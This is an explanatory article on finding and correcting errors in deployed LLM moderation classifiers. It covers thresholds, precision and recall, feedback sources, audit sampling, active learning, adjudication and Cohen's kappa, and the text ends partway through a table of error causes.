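# Correcting a deployed language-model classifier with human feedback and labelled examples

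## What a language-model classifier is and how it errs after release

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, as a spam filter does with email. An LLM classifier does this with a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies use LLM classifiers to judge whether a comment breaks a site's rules, to send support requests to the right team, and to screen the answers of other AI systems. The policy is the set of written rules for which label an input should get.

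Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce the content rules on its apps. By June, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of the company's review requests, according to Financial Times reporting that Wallace (2026) cites in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. The models still make many errors, and the people affected appeal. Their corrections can improve a classifier if its operators know what kind of system it is and what kind of error it made.

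### How text becomes a decision

The developer of an LLM classifier typically assembles a prompt from three parts: an instruction that states the task, the policy, and the input to classify. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who train moderation models at Meta, print a template in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. It supplies the content along with the account's name, bio, country and follower count, goes through the policies as numbered steps, and asks for an answer to each in a fixed format. The model returns a label and, often, a probability p that the input violates the policy. The developer picks a threshold τ, and the rule is:

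flag the input if p ≥ τ

Liu and colleagues set τ using a validation set, labelled examples separate from the training data, so that the flags meet a target for accuracy or cost.

The probability comes from the way a language model produces text. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a standard formula turns logits into probabilities. ShieldGemma, a safety model from Google, uses the logits for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question whether a text violates a policy. With logits z_yes and z_no, the probability of "Yes" as against "No" is:

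p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

For instance, logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give p ≈ 0.82, which counts as a violation at ShieldGemma's threshold of 0.5. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports this threshold in an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs.

Some classifiers give no usable probability, or a misleading one. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, writes "unsafe" and a list of category codes but gives no score for each category, so a threshold is hard to apply. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) reconstructs the missing scores from the token probabilities. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning often already contains the conclusion. The label's probability then lands near 0 or near 1 even when the case is doubtful, so a threshold can barely separate doubtful cases from clear ones. On one of Liu and colleagues'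 tasks, the model could catch only 5% of violations if 90% of its flags had to be right. They changed the prompt so that the model gave a first label, answered sub-questions about the evidence, and then gave its final label. It then caught 59% at the same standard. Averaging the probability over several sampled lines of reasoning also helped, but on another task it added only 3 to 5 percentage points.

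The operator chooses what happens at a given score. Roblox (2025), the gaming platform, published a classifier that detects attempts in chat to share or obtain personal information. Its successor has three labels, and Roblox recommends a separate threshold for each: 0.60 for asking for personal information, 0.55 for giving it, and 0.10 for directing someone to another app or site. A message that scored 0.30 on all three would be flagged only for directing someone to another app or site. An operator can also set two thresholds and handle the scores between them differently. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk-control model that re-examines cases caught by an older system. It escalates the clearest violations, releases the clearest false alarms, and leaves the rest to the existing process. It automatically escalates only about 10% of the cases.

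### Three kinds of LLM classifier

The simplest LLM classifier is a general-purpose model with a prompt. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses one to estimate how often users see forbidden content. The prompt contains a policy description reviewed by subject experts, and the model returns a label, a short reason and a confidence. Pinterest did not train the model on its own labels. The team estimates that the model labels content about 15 times faster than human reviewers and more than 10 times cheaper, at comparable quality.

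Other developers train a model to apply whatever policy arrives with the input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one such model, and Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built another, *AdaGuard*, which checks the actions of AI agents against policies of 1 to 100 rules. These models are difficult to train because a model can score well on ordinary data by learning what usually looks offensive, without using the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) removed that shortcut in *CoPE*. For each of seven areas, such as hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a policy of moderate strictness and four stricter or looser versions. For some areas they added variants that differed only in a definition, such as which groups a hate speech rule protects. The correct label for the same comment then differed between policies, so the model needed the policy text to determine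 it. The finished model has 9 billion parameters and outputs a single token, 0 or 1.

Roblox's classifier is a third kind, a model fine-tuned on labels for one task. The company started with XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a language model that is far smaller than a chatbot and outputs scores instead of text, and trained it on human-labelled and synthetic chat lines. The input doesn't include the policy. As OpenAI points out, this kind of classifier has to infer the rules from similarities among the labelled examples, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. It is fast, though, and Roblox's handles peaks of more than 200,000 queries a second.

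These kinds overlap. Liu and colleagues put the policy in the prompt and also train the model on labels for the task. ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, yet Chakrabarti and colleagues list it among models with pre-defined policies.

### False positives, false negatives, precision and recall

Suppose a news site runs a classifier over 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 break its rules. The classifier flags 2,580 comments, and 1,600 of those do break the rules.

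| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 980 | 2,580 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 97,020 | 97,420 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The 980 comments flagged wrongly are false positives, and the 400 violations the classifier missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that were violations, 1,600 / 2,580, or 62%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier caught, 1,600 / 2,000, or 80%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never flagged anything would label 98% of comments correctly, compared with 98.6% for this classifier.

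Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. The classifier in the example wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable comments (980 of 98,000), but these mistakes make up 38% of all flags because most comments are acceptable. If only 200 of the 100,000 comments broke the rules, the same classifier would correctly flag 160 of them and wrongly flag 998 others, and precision would fall to 14%. Dobi and colleagues note that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of the detections wrong. They therefore tune their prompts to reduce false positives while maintaining a minimum recall.

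A higher threshold means fewer flags, so recall can only fall or stay the same, while precision usually rises. Classifiers also differ widely in precision and recall before anyone adjusts them. In Chakrabarti and colleagues' test on harassment, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%, so every flag was right but it missed five violations in six. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, had a precision of 35% and a recall of 87%. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a real case close to the running example, Anthropic's Haiku model labelled 1.25 million comments on online news articles and flagged 22% of them. It caught 65% of the comments labelled toxic in the reference data and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. Those figures imply that about 8% of the comments were toxic and that only around a fifth of the flags were correct.

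### Why tests miss errors that appear later

Test data often differ from real traffic, for example in the share of violations. If the news site had tested its classifier on 1,000 violations and 1,000 acceptable comments, at the same error rates it would have flagged 800 of the violations and 10 of the acceptable comments, a precision of almost 99%. Precision would then have dropped to 62% after release, even though the classifier had not changed.

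Content and label definitions also differ between datasets. Roblox's first model reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 94% on its own chat and 45% on a public dataset of personal information. Part of the gap comes from the labels, since the public dataset marks names and numbers in text, while Roblox's data marks attempts to exchange them in conversation. An overall score can also be high when a model does poorly on rare categories. *GMP*, a moderation benchmark (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models could find every violation in a text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 0.79 with all labels pooled, but 0.54 when each category counted equally, because it did worse on rare categories such as drug abuse.

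After release, a classifier's inputs change, which engineers call drift. *LLM-as-classifier*, a Google paper (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), describes how a product launch can alter the traffic overnight, while users' vocabulary shifts more slowly. When a new topic fits none of the labels, the classifier still has to pick one, so it picks the closest. Dobi and colleagues list updates to the model itself among the things that can shift an LLM's labels.

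When rules change, the same comment can need a different label. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this for images by keeping the picture fixed and switching the policy so that the correct decision flips. Putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Dong and colleagues gave more than 20 models separate rules for news livestreams, esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. The models often failed to update their judgements, especially where the rules allowed something that safety training had taught them to treat as harmful. Newer models have since overtaken those in the test, so the size of the problem today is uncertain. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns of the opposite failure, in which a small change in a policy's wording flips decisions on content that the change was never meant to affect.

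People also adapt to the filter. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) studies the coded expressions that some social media users routinely invent to avoid moderation. On Roblox, users spell out letters as "alpha, bravo", swap characters, or call a social network the "yellow sun app". University researchers audited about two million Roblox chat messages and found that the platform's filter had missed grooming attempts, threats and references to self-harm, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*. The audit covered Roblox's chat filtering in general, so it does not measure the personal-information model on its own.

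For this reason, scores from different dates are hard to compare. Roblox earlier reported an F1 of 94% for its first model, but now reports 63% for that model on a refreshed internal test set. New evasions may explain some of the drop, but the test set is also different, and the company gave the old model only the target user's messages, without the surrounding conversation.

### Where a correction can go

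A language model's output depends on the text in its prompt and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. An operator can change the prompt, the weights, or the system around the model.

The operator can change the prompt by rewriting the instruction or the policy, or by adding in-context examples, which are inputs shown with their correct labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a prompt with a written safety policy, ten labelled posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts for contrast. Such examples steer the model without changing its weights, as You and colleagues note, and they stop affecting it when the operator deletes them.

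The parts around the model include the threshold, any second model that checks the first, and any store of past decisions. *Case as Judge* uses a library of labelled cases, and each case similar enough to a new item counts as one vote on that item's label. When the policy changes, the operator relabels the stored cases without changing the models.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the operator supplies inputs with their correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that it gives the correct labels a higher probability. With LoRA, the method used to train CoPE, the algorithm adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

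Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it trains the model on its own answers. The model produces several answers to an input, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from human judgements, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a check against a known correct label. After either kind of training, the correction applies to every later input without any addition to the prompt. To undo it, the operator has to restore the earlier weights or remove the added matrices.

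## Collecting feedback and finding the errors nobody reports

All of these corrections need examples of the classifier's errors. People will report some errors to the operator, who has to look for the rest.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

| Source | Which decisions it covers | What it gives the operator | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Flags that the author disputes | A possible false positive | All misses, and wrong flags that authors accept |
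| User report | Items that someone saw and disliked | A possible false negative | Misses that nobody saw or reported |
| Moderator's override | Items in the review queue | A replacement label | Everything outside the queue |
| Thumbs up or down | Answers that a user rated | Whether the user agreed | The right label, if there are more than two |
| Edit | Outputs that a user changed | A replacement, and the size of the change | Errors the user left in |
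| Audit sample | A random draw from all traffic | Labels for right and wrong decisions alike | Rare errors, unless the sample is large or targeted |

A user's appeal doesn't establish that a decision was wrong until a reviewer has checked it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal channels. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* put the share at 39.1% for the 45.3 million complaints that very large platforms decided in the second half of 2025, counting partial reversals. Since most of the original decisions stood, an operator who labelled every appealed item "acceptable" would get most of those labels wrong. A failed appeal is still useful because it confirms that a flag was right.

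People also appeal when a platform rejects their report, claiming that it missed a violation. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, counts the two kinds of appeal separately. Some of the reporters' appeals were new reports about other content, so an operator has to sort them before counting them.

Reviewers also need to see the content the classifier scored. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews platforms' decisions out of court, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to give it the content in question in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. An operator can avoid this problem by storing the input, its context, the score and the policy version with each decision.

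A user report points to a possible false negative. The number of reports an operator acts on depends partly on how many it can read. For example, Google says its Gemini models helped it act on four times as many user reports about ads in 2025 as in the year before. That increase doesn't show that four times as many bad ads got through.

A moderator who overrides the classifier knows the policy, supplies the correct label directly, and can also give a reason. *Towards Simple Hybrid Language Model Reasoning Through Human Explanations Enhanced Prompts* (Clavié, Soulié and colleagues) describes a job site where a language model decides which vacancies suit recent graduates. When a reviewer finds a mistake, they write a short explanation of what was wrong with the model's reasoning.

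A thumbs-up confirms the classifier's label, but a thumbs-down identifies the right one only when there are just two labels, such as "violates" and "acceptable". If the classifier sends support requests to twenty teams, a thumbs-down on "billing" leaves nineteen possibilities. The simplest solution is to show a list of labels after every thumbs-down. Without one, the operator has to send the item to a reviewer or use a training method that needs only approval or disapproval.

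More detailed feedback takes more effort, and people tire of giving it. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) analysed how 136 people checked AI-written descriptions of up to 100 short videos in half an hour. Each person used one method throughout: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing them, or writing freely. Answering yes or no was fastest. Free text scored highest for quality at first, but in the last quarter of the session it fell below marking and replacing words.

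To get detailed feedback cheaply, the same researchers had a language model turn each yes or no into a full sentence. They then trained two video models on these sentences, and the accuracy of one fell by 39 percentage points because the language model often made up the missing correction. The test used only ten clips, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The same problem would arise with a classifier that has twenty labels, because a language model told only that a label is wrong has to guess the correct one.

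When a user edits a model's output, the edit provides several kinds of feedback. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit gives a corrected output, a preference for the new version over the old, and a cost, measured by how much the user changed. For a classifier, the corrected output is a new label. The cost is more useful when the classifier also writes a reason, since a reason that needed rewriting was probably worse than one that needed only a word changed. Misra and colleagues warn that users may fix an answer only partly. For example, a moderator might correct the category of a violation but leave a wrong severity rating in place.

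They expect edits to be of reasonable quality because users need the result for their own work. This reasoning doesn't apply to appeals, because someone whose comment was removed may want it back whether or not it broke the rules.

### Why volunteered feedback misleads

The news site's classifier wrongly flagged 980 comments and missed 400 violations, or 2.45 false positives for every false negative. Suppose that 30% of the wrongly flagged users appeal and that readers report 10% of the misses. Reviewers then see 294 false positives and 40 false negatives, a ratio of about 7.4. The distortion depends only on the two rates:

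observed ratio = true ratio × (appeal rate / report rate) = 2.45 × (0.30 / 0.10) ≈ 7.4

If the site knew both rates, it could correct for the distortion by division, but it doesn't know them because it has no count of unreported errors.

Training on these reports alone would make the classifier too lenient. False positives make up 88% of the 334 corrected examples but only 71% of the classifier's real errors. The corrections also leave out every decision the classifier got right. Suppose 100 flagged comments contain the same insult, and 62 of them break the rules. If users appeal 30% of the other 38, the training data gains about 11 acceptable comments with that insult and none of the 62 violations. The model can easily learn that the insult is harmless. Adding confirmed flags, including those from failed appeals, restores some of the missing violations.

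The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of precision. If 10% of the 1,600 users whom the site rightly flagged also appeal, reviewers receive 294 justified appeals and 160 unjustified ones. They reverse 65% of the appealed decisions, although only 38% of all flags were wrong. If more of the rightly flagged users appealed, the reversal rate could fall below 38%. For the same reason, the European reversal figures can't be used to work out how often the platforms' decisions are wrong overall.

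Some errors produce no complaint. If a job site's classifier wrongly rejects a suitable job, the graduate never sees it and so can't object. Clicks can also mislead. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who detect offensive ads at Google, note that people click on shocking ads and that an advertising system may take those clicks as a sign of relevance.

### False and coordinated reports

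People can also knowingly file false reports, alone or in organised groups. If 200 people each report the same ten acceptable comments by a writer they dislike, the news site receives 2,000 false reports, against 40 genuine ones. If the operator turned each report into a "violates" label, the false labels would far outnumber the real corrections.

The first defence is to treat a report as a reason to review an item, and to use only the reviewer's decision as the label. The second is to count items instead of reports, which reduces the 2,000 reports to ten comments. Repeats are common even without a campaign. Duplicates made up 10% of the user appeals that Automattic counted. An operator can also prioritise reports from people whose earlier reports reviewers confirmed. Maynard notes that Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms suspend serial abusers.

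Review removes the false labels, but a mass-reporting campaign still influences which comments reviewers see. If campaigners report everything that members of one group write, reviewers will find more of that group's real violations than of anyone else's. A model trained on those labels may associate the group's vocabulary with breaking the rules. A random audit is a useful check on the complaint data because filing more reports doesn't change which comments the audit samples.

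### Auditing flagged and passed items

An audit has to cover both the comments the classifier passed and those it flagged. The flagged comments are easier to audit because a random sample of 500, which would include about 190 false positives, is enough to estimate precision to within about 4 percentage points.

Misses are much harder to find. The site passed 97,420 comments, of which 400 break the rules, so an audit of 1,000 passed comments chosen uniformly at random would find about four. Each miss found adds about 97 to the estimated total, so the site would estimate 195 misses if the auditors happened to find two and 585 if they found six.

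The site can find more misses by sampling heavily near the threshold, where the classifier was least sure. Suppose 5,000 of the passed comments scored just below the threshold and contain 300 of the 400 misses. If auditors labelled 500 of these and 500 of the other 92,420, they would find about 30 misses in the first group and usually none or one in the second.

A plain count would now suggest that about 3% of passed comments break the rules, when the true figure is 0.4%. To correct for this, the site gives each item a weight of one over π, its probability of selection:

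estimated number of misses = the sum of 1/π over all the misses found

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A comment near the threshold had a 500/5,000 probability of being sampled, so it counts as 10 comments. One from the second group had a probability of 500/92,420, so it counts as about 185. Over many audits, the auditors would find an average of 30 misses in the first group and 0.54 in the second. The estimate would therefore average 30 × 10 + 0.54 × 185, or about 400, which is the true number of misses.

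The estimate's typical error (its standard deviation) also falls, from about 196 misses with the uniform audit to about 145. Sampling even more heavily near the threshold can increase the error again. With 800 comments from near the threshold and 200 from the rest, auditors would find about 48 misses, but each miss found in the rest would count as 462, and the typical error would rise to about 218. Every item needs some chance of selection, because an audit that took no comments from the rest could never detect the 100 misses there, whatever the weights.

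At the job site that Clavié and colleagues describe, reviewers check every job the model accepts but only 5 to 10% of those it rejects. If the site picks those rejections at random, each wrongly rejected job that reviewers find represents 10 to 20 such jobs. If the model wrongly accepted as many jobs as it wrongly rejected, reviewers would find 10 to 20 times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections. Corrections based on those unweighted counts would make the model too strict, the opposite of what happens at the news site.

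Kumar and colleagues needed labelled ads for a classifier that judges an ad together with the user's search. An ad for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless by itself, but not as a response to a search for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. The team sampled both ads that users saw and ads that existing filters had rejected. With shown ads alone, the training data would have lacked the offensive examples that the filters already caught, and a new model might have failed to recognise them. Even with both sources, offensive pairs were extremely rare, and human raters struggled to stay attentive and consistent while reviewing mostly harmless ones.

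### Choosing which items to label

An operator can choose items more freely for training data than for an audit. In active learning, the current model helps select which items people label next. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues explain the benefit with coloured shapes in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. If a model has seen only red squares and blue circles, it could classify them by either shape or colour. Another red square wouldn't show which is intended, but a labelled blue square would. The researchers found that pretrained models are better at picking out such examples than models without pretraining.

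OpenAI used active learning for its 2022 moderation system because violations were rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm. They chose some items for labelling at random, so that part of the data still resembled real traffic. They also chose items that scored above a threshold, which were likely violations, and items with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

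To test the mixture, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round the current model scored 500,000 items from real traffic, and they added about 2,000 of them to the training data. About 40% of the actively chosen items fell into at least one undesired category, against 3.4% of items chosen at random. Depending on the category, active selection found 10 to 22 times as many undesired items as random selection. Models trained on the actively chosen items also improved more in every category than those trained on random items.

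Two of OpenAI's routes depend on the current model's score, so they miss errors the model is confident about. For example, only the random route can find a violation that scores 0.01, because that score is neither above the threshold nor close to 0.5. Models that reason in writing before they answer tend to make more of these confident errors.

Searching by similarity can find some of these confident misses. Kumar and colleagues started with ads that people had labelled offensive, linked ads with similar images and landing pages into a network, and spread the "offensive" label along the links. They used the ads that scored high enough to find borderline pairs for the training data, among both shown and rejected ads. This method can catch an ad that reuses an offensive picture with new wording. In a live test, the finished system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairs than the old one, with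 the same false positive rate. The system also used training labels from a much stronger model, so the similarity search can account for only part of the improvement. An operator of a text classifier could similarly look for passed items that resemble each confirmed miss.

It also helps to choose varied items for review, since a hundred uncertain items may be near copies of one another. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) started with 400 million ad images. They filtered them, removed duplicates and sampled for diversity, which left 400,000 for a language model to review. They then copied each decision to similar images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The same approach would save human reviewers' time, but any mistake in a label would spread to similar items.

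Clustering, which groups similar items, can also spread the labelling effort more evenly across categories. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) compares four ways of choosing examples for a safety classifier. Selection by cluster gave the most even error rates across categories, with a standard deviation of 29.7 against 33.8 for random choice. The improvement is modest, and in text classification random choice sometimes does better than active selection. An operator can check which works better by labelling a random batch of the same size and comparing the results.

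Google Research reported a much larger reduction in training data in August 2025, in an experiment on unsafe ads such as clickbait. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the method. A language model first labels a large pool of ads with few or no examples in its prompt. The researchers cluster the ads it labelled clickbait and, separately, those it labelled benign. Where a cluster of one kind overlaps a cluster of the other, the model has given similar ads different labels. Experts label the confusing ads from these overlaps. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the expert labels, look for new disagreements, and repeat until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

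After five or six rounds, the experiment had used about 250 to 450 expert labels, where the earlier method used about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. This cut the number of labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400. In a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa to discount agreement expected by chance, was 55 to 65% higher than after training on the crowd's labels. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title is the largest Google reports from its production systems.

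The comparison changed both the choice of ads and the people who labelled them, so some of the gain may come from better labels. A fairer test of the selection method would have had experts label an equal number of random ads. *Note's Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, another summary of Google's post, adds that Google used the expert labels both to fine-tune and to evaluate the models. An operator who copies the method should use different ads for each purpose. The operator also needs a separate random sample, because accuracy on ads chosen for being confusing is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary traffic, where fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait.

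## Turning feedback into reliable labels and diagnosing the error

The news site now has a queue of appeals, reports and audited comments. Before using them, it has to decide the correct label for each comment. It also has to find the cause of each confirmed error, since rewriting a rule won't help if the problem is the threshold.

### Adjudication

Adjudication is how reviewers settle a doubtful label. Two reviewers who took no part in the original decision label the comment separately. Neither sees the classifier's score, the complaint or the other's answer, because any of these could sway their judgement. The site accepts the label if both reviewers agree and sends the comment to a policy expert if they don't.

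Studies differ in whether the expert sees the earlier answers. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), an evaluation of AI-generated content, a third reviewer assessed 201 disputed outputs without seeing the earlier human scores or an AI judge's scores. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist saw both annotators' answers side by side, with their evidence and comments, and could adopt either or give a different one. Seeing the earlier answers helps an expert notice evidence that one reviewer missed, but it can bias the expert towards one of them. The site could have its expert label the comment first and read the other answers afterwards.

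The expert has to base the decision on the policy, even when most reviewers favour a different label. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation benchmark, adjudicators ask whether the policy text and the available evidence support a stable interpretation. They then confirm the label, revise it or remove the item. They remove an item if, for example, the context is insufficient or the policy is ambiguous. The news site would leave such comments out of its training and test data, but it should keep a list of them because they show where the policy or the input needs to be improved.

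The expert records a reason with each label, ideally the clause that applied and the words in the comment that triggered it. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026) labelled job adverts for whether they asked for communication skills. They used an AI model as a third annotator and required it to cite evidence, which revealed passages the human annotators had overlooked. The model also sometimes cited phrases that weren't in the advert, so someone has to check a model's quotations against the text.

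Where experts still disagree after discussion, they should write a rule that decides the case. For instance, the job-advert team ruled that "GPU-to-GPU communication" doesn't count as a communication skill, because it takes place between machines. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) measured agreement as its authors revised their guidelines over four sets of tweets. Agreement rose more sharply after they defined more precisely which content was in scope. After such a change, the site has to relabel any earlier comments that the new rule affects.

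### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 reported comments. Both call 40 of them violations and both call another 40 acceptable. On the remaining 20 they differ, with each reviewer calling 10 comments violations that the other accepts. They agree on 80% of the comments, but some of that agreement is luck. Each reviewer calls half of the comments violations, so if both had labelled at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

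κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two people who labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* had a kappa of 0.81.

When violations are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on almost every comment. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 random comments. Both flag the same 10 as violations, and each flags 10 more that the other accepts. They agree on 98% of the comments, yet kappa is only 0.49, because reviewers who each flag 2% of comments would agree on about 96% by chance. *VABench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, argues that kappa understates agreement in such cases. But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement, since the reviewers agreed on only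 10 of the 30 comments that either of them flagged. Kappa is best reported with the raw counts, and a kappa from the complaint queue should not be compared with one from a random audit.

The site should also calculate kappa separately for each rule, because a pooled figure can hide poor agreement on one of them. In Azamnouri and colleagues' study, the two humans agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.97 for collaboration skills and 0.91 for communication skills. A small Llama model agreed with them fairly well on collaboration (0.72 to 0.75) but poorly on communication (0.42). A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers who misread a rule in the same way will still agree.

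### Why reviewers' standards shift

Reviewers also come to disagree with their own earlier decisions. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls one form of this "criteria drift". In the study, nine practitioners graded a language model's output on the simple task of picking out well-known people and things in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they met a kind of mistake they hadn't anticipated, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept answers made up mostly of proper nouns. Although participants needed criteria to grade, they had to grade some outputs before they knew what their criteria were.

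One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A reviewer who does this makes the labels look more reliable than they are. To prevent this, the site can treat the first few dozen labels under a new rule as a trial, let reviewers change them, and only then finalize the rule's wording. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool built on the same idea, in which users derive criteria from examples instead of writing them all in advance.

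Some of the shift comes from annotators learning. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept only 65% of their original technique labels. Models trained on the later labels did slightly better, which suggests that the annotators had improved, but the gains came from only about 150 texts.

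Other shifts look more like noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score barely changed, but individual scores varied so much that only a change of more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale would clearly indicate a new opinion. They also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings. Its apparent improvement disappeared when they corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. A classifier tuned to one month's reviewers could likewise seem to improve or decline the next month because the reviewers' judgments had changed.

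Hidden repeats can detect this. The site mixes some previously labelled comments into each batch and counts how many receive the same label again. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, repeated 80 items. One annotator gave 61 of them the same label again, and the other gave 67 the same label. The second annotator also called 5.6% of recent examples "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on different days. If one batch had held the old classifier's errors and the other the new classifier's, that shift alone could have looked like a change in quality. Shuffling both versions' errors into the same batch prevents this.

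### How wrong labels mislead a correction

Even a few wrong labels can lead an operator to make the wrong correction when violations are rare. Suppose auditors label all 100,000 of the news site's comments and get 1% of them wrong at random. They correctly label 1,980 of the 2,000 violations, but they also label 980 acceptable comments as violations. A third of the comments they label as violations are therefore acceptable. The classifier flagged about 1,584 of the correctly labelled violations but only about 10 of the mislabelled acceptable comments, so its measured recall is 1,594 / 2,960, or 54%, while its true recall is 80%. An operator who trusted the audit would make the classifier stricter and take down more acceptable comments.

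Wrong labels are common even in established test sets. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic methods for improving prompts at Amazon. On 162 test items, or 4.6% of the total, three of the methods gave the same answer in all five runs, and that answer disagreed with the label. The researchers reviewed these items and found that most were clearly mislabelled and the rest were ambiguous. Removing all 162 left the gap between two of the methods unchanged at 0.3 points, so the bad labels had not distorted that comparison. They did distort the scores, because even a perfect classifier would lose points on every mislabelled item.

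A wrong label can do more damage when someone writes a rule from it. In the same study, one misclassified question led to a new rule that fixed more than 25 others. A rule based on a mislabelled example could cause the classifier to misclassify just as many.

The site can use the same pattern to find suspect labels. When several different versions of a classifier all disagree with a label, reviewers should label the comment blind again. The models may still all be wrong. In TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, the correct label for "What is the first personal computer company?" is "human beings", because the dataset's creators put organisations in that category. One of the methods did not capture this convention and chose "entities" for such questions in every run.

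### What expert labels cost

Liu and colleagues describe how slow and expensive careful labelling is at Meta. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of those labels need further rounds of review and correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of human labelling at least tenfold.

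The news site's reviewers had 454 appealed comments and 40 reported violations. Labelling each one twice would take 988 labels, or more than three weeks' work at 300 a week. The site could save time by giving a second label only to the comments in the final test and a random share of the rest. Azamnouri and colleagues suggest that an AI model could do the routine labelling while people handle borderline cases and regular audits. The audits would need to include comments the model labelled with high confidence, because a model similar to the classifier may make the same high-confidence mistakes.

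### Finding the cause of a group of errors

Errors are easier to diagnose in groups than one at a time. The site can group its errors by the label the classifier gave and the correct label. Cui and colleagues did this for prompts that contained 20 examples. On TREC, the three most common confusions made up 61% of the errors, so one new rule could fix many of them. On a set of banking requests with 77 labels, the top three made up only 11%.

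Errors scattered across many label pairs can still share a cause. In a dataset of digital-assistant requests sorted into 150 labels, the same researchers found many rare confusions between doing something and asking about it, such as setting a reminder and checking one. Counting errors by label pair would miss this pattern, but reviewers' recorded reasons could reveal it.

The next table lists six possible causes in the order in which it makes sense to check them.

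| Cause | Quick check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | New reviewers label 20 of the items blind | Correct the labels and leave the classifier alone |
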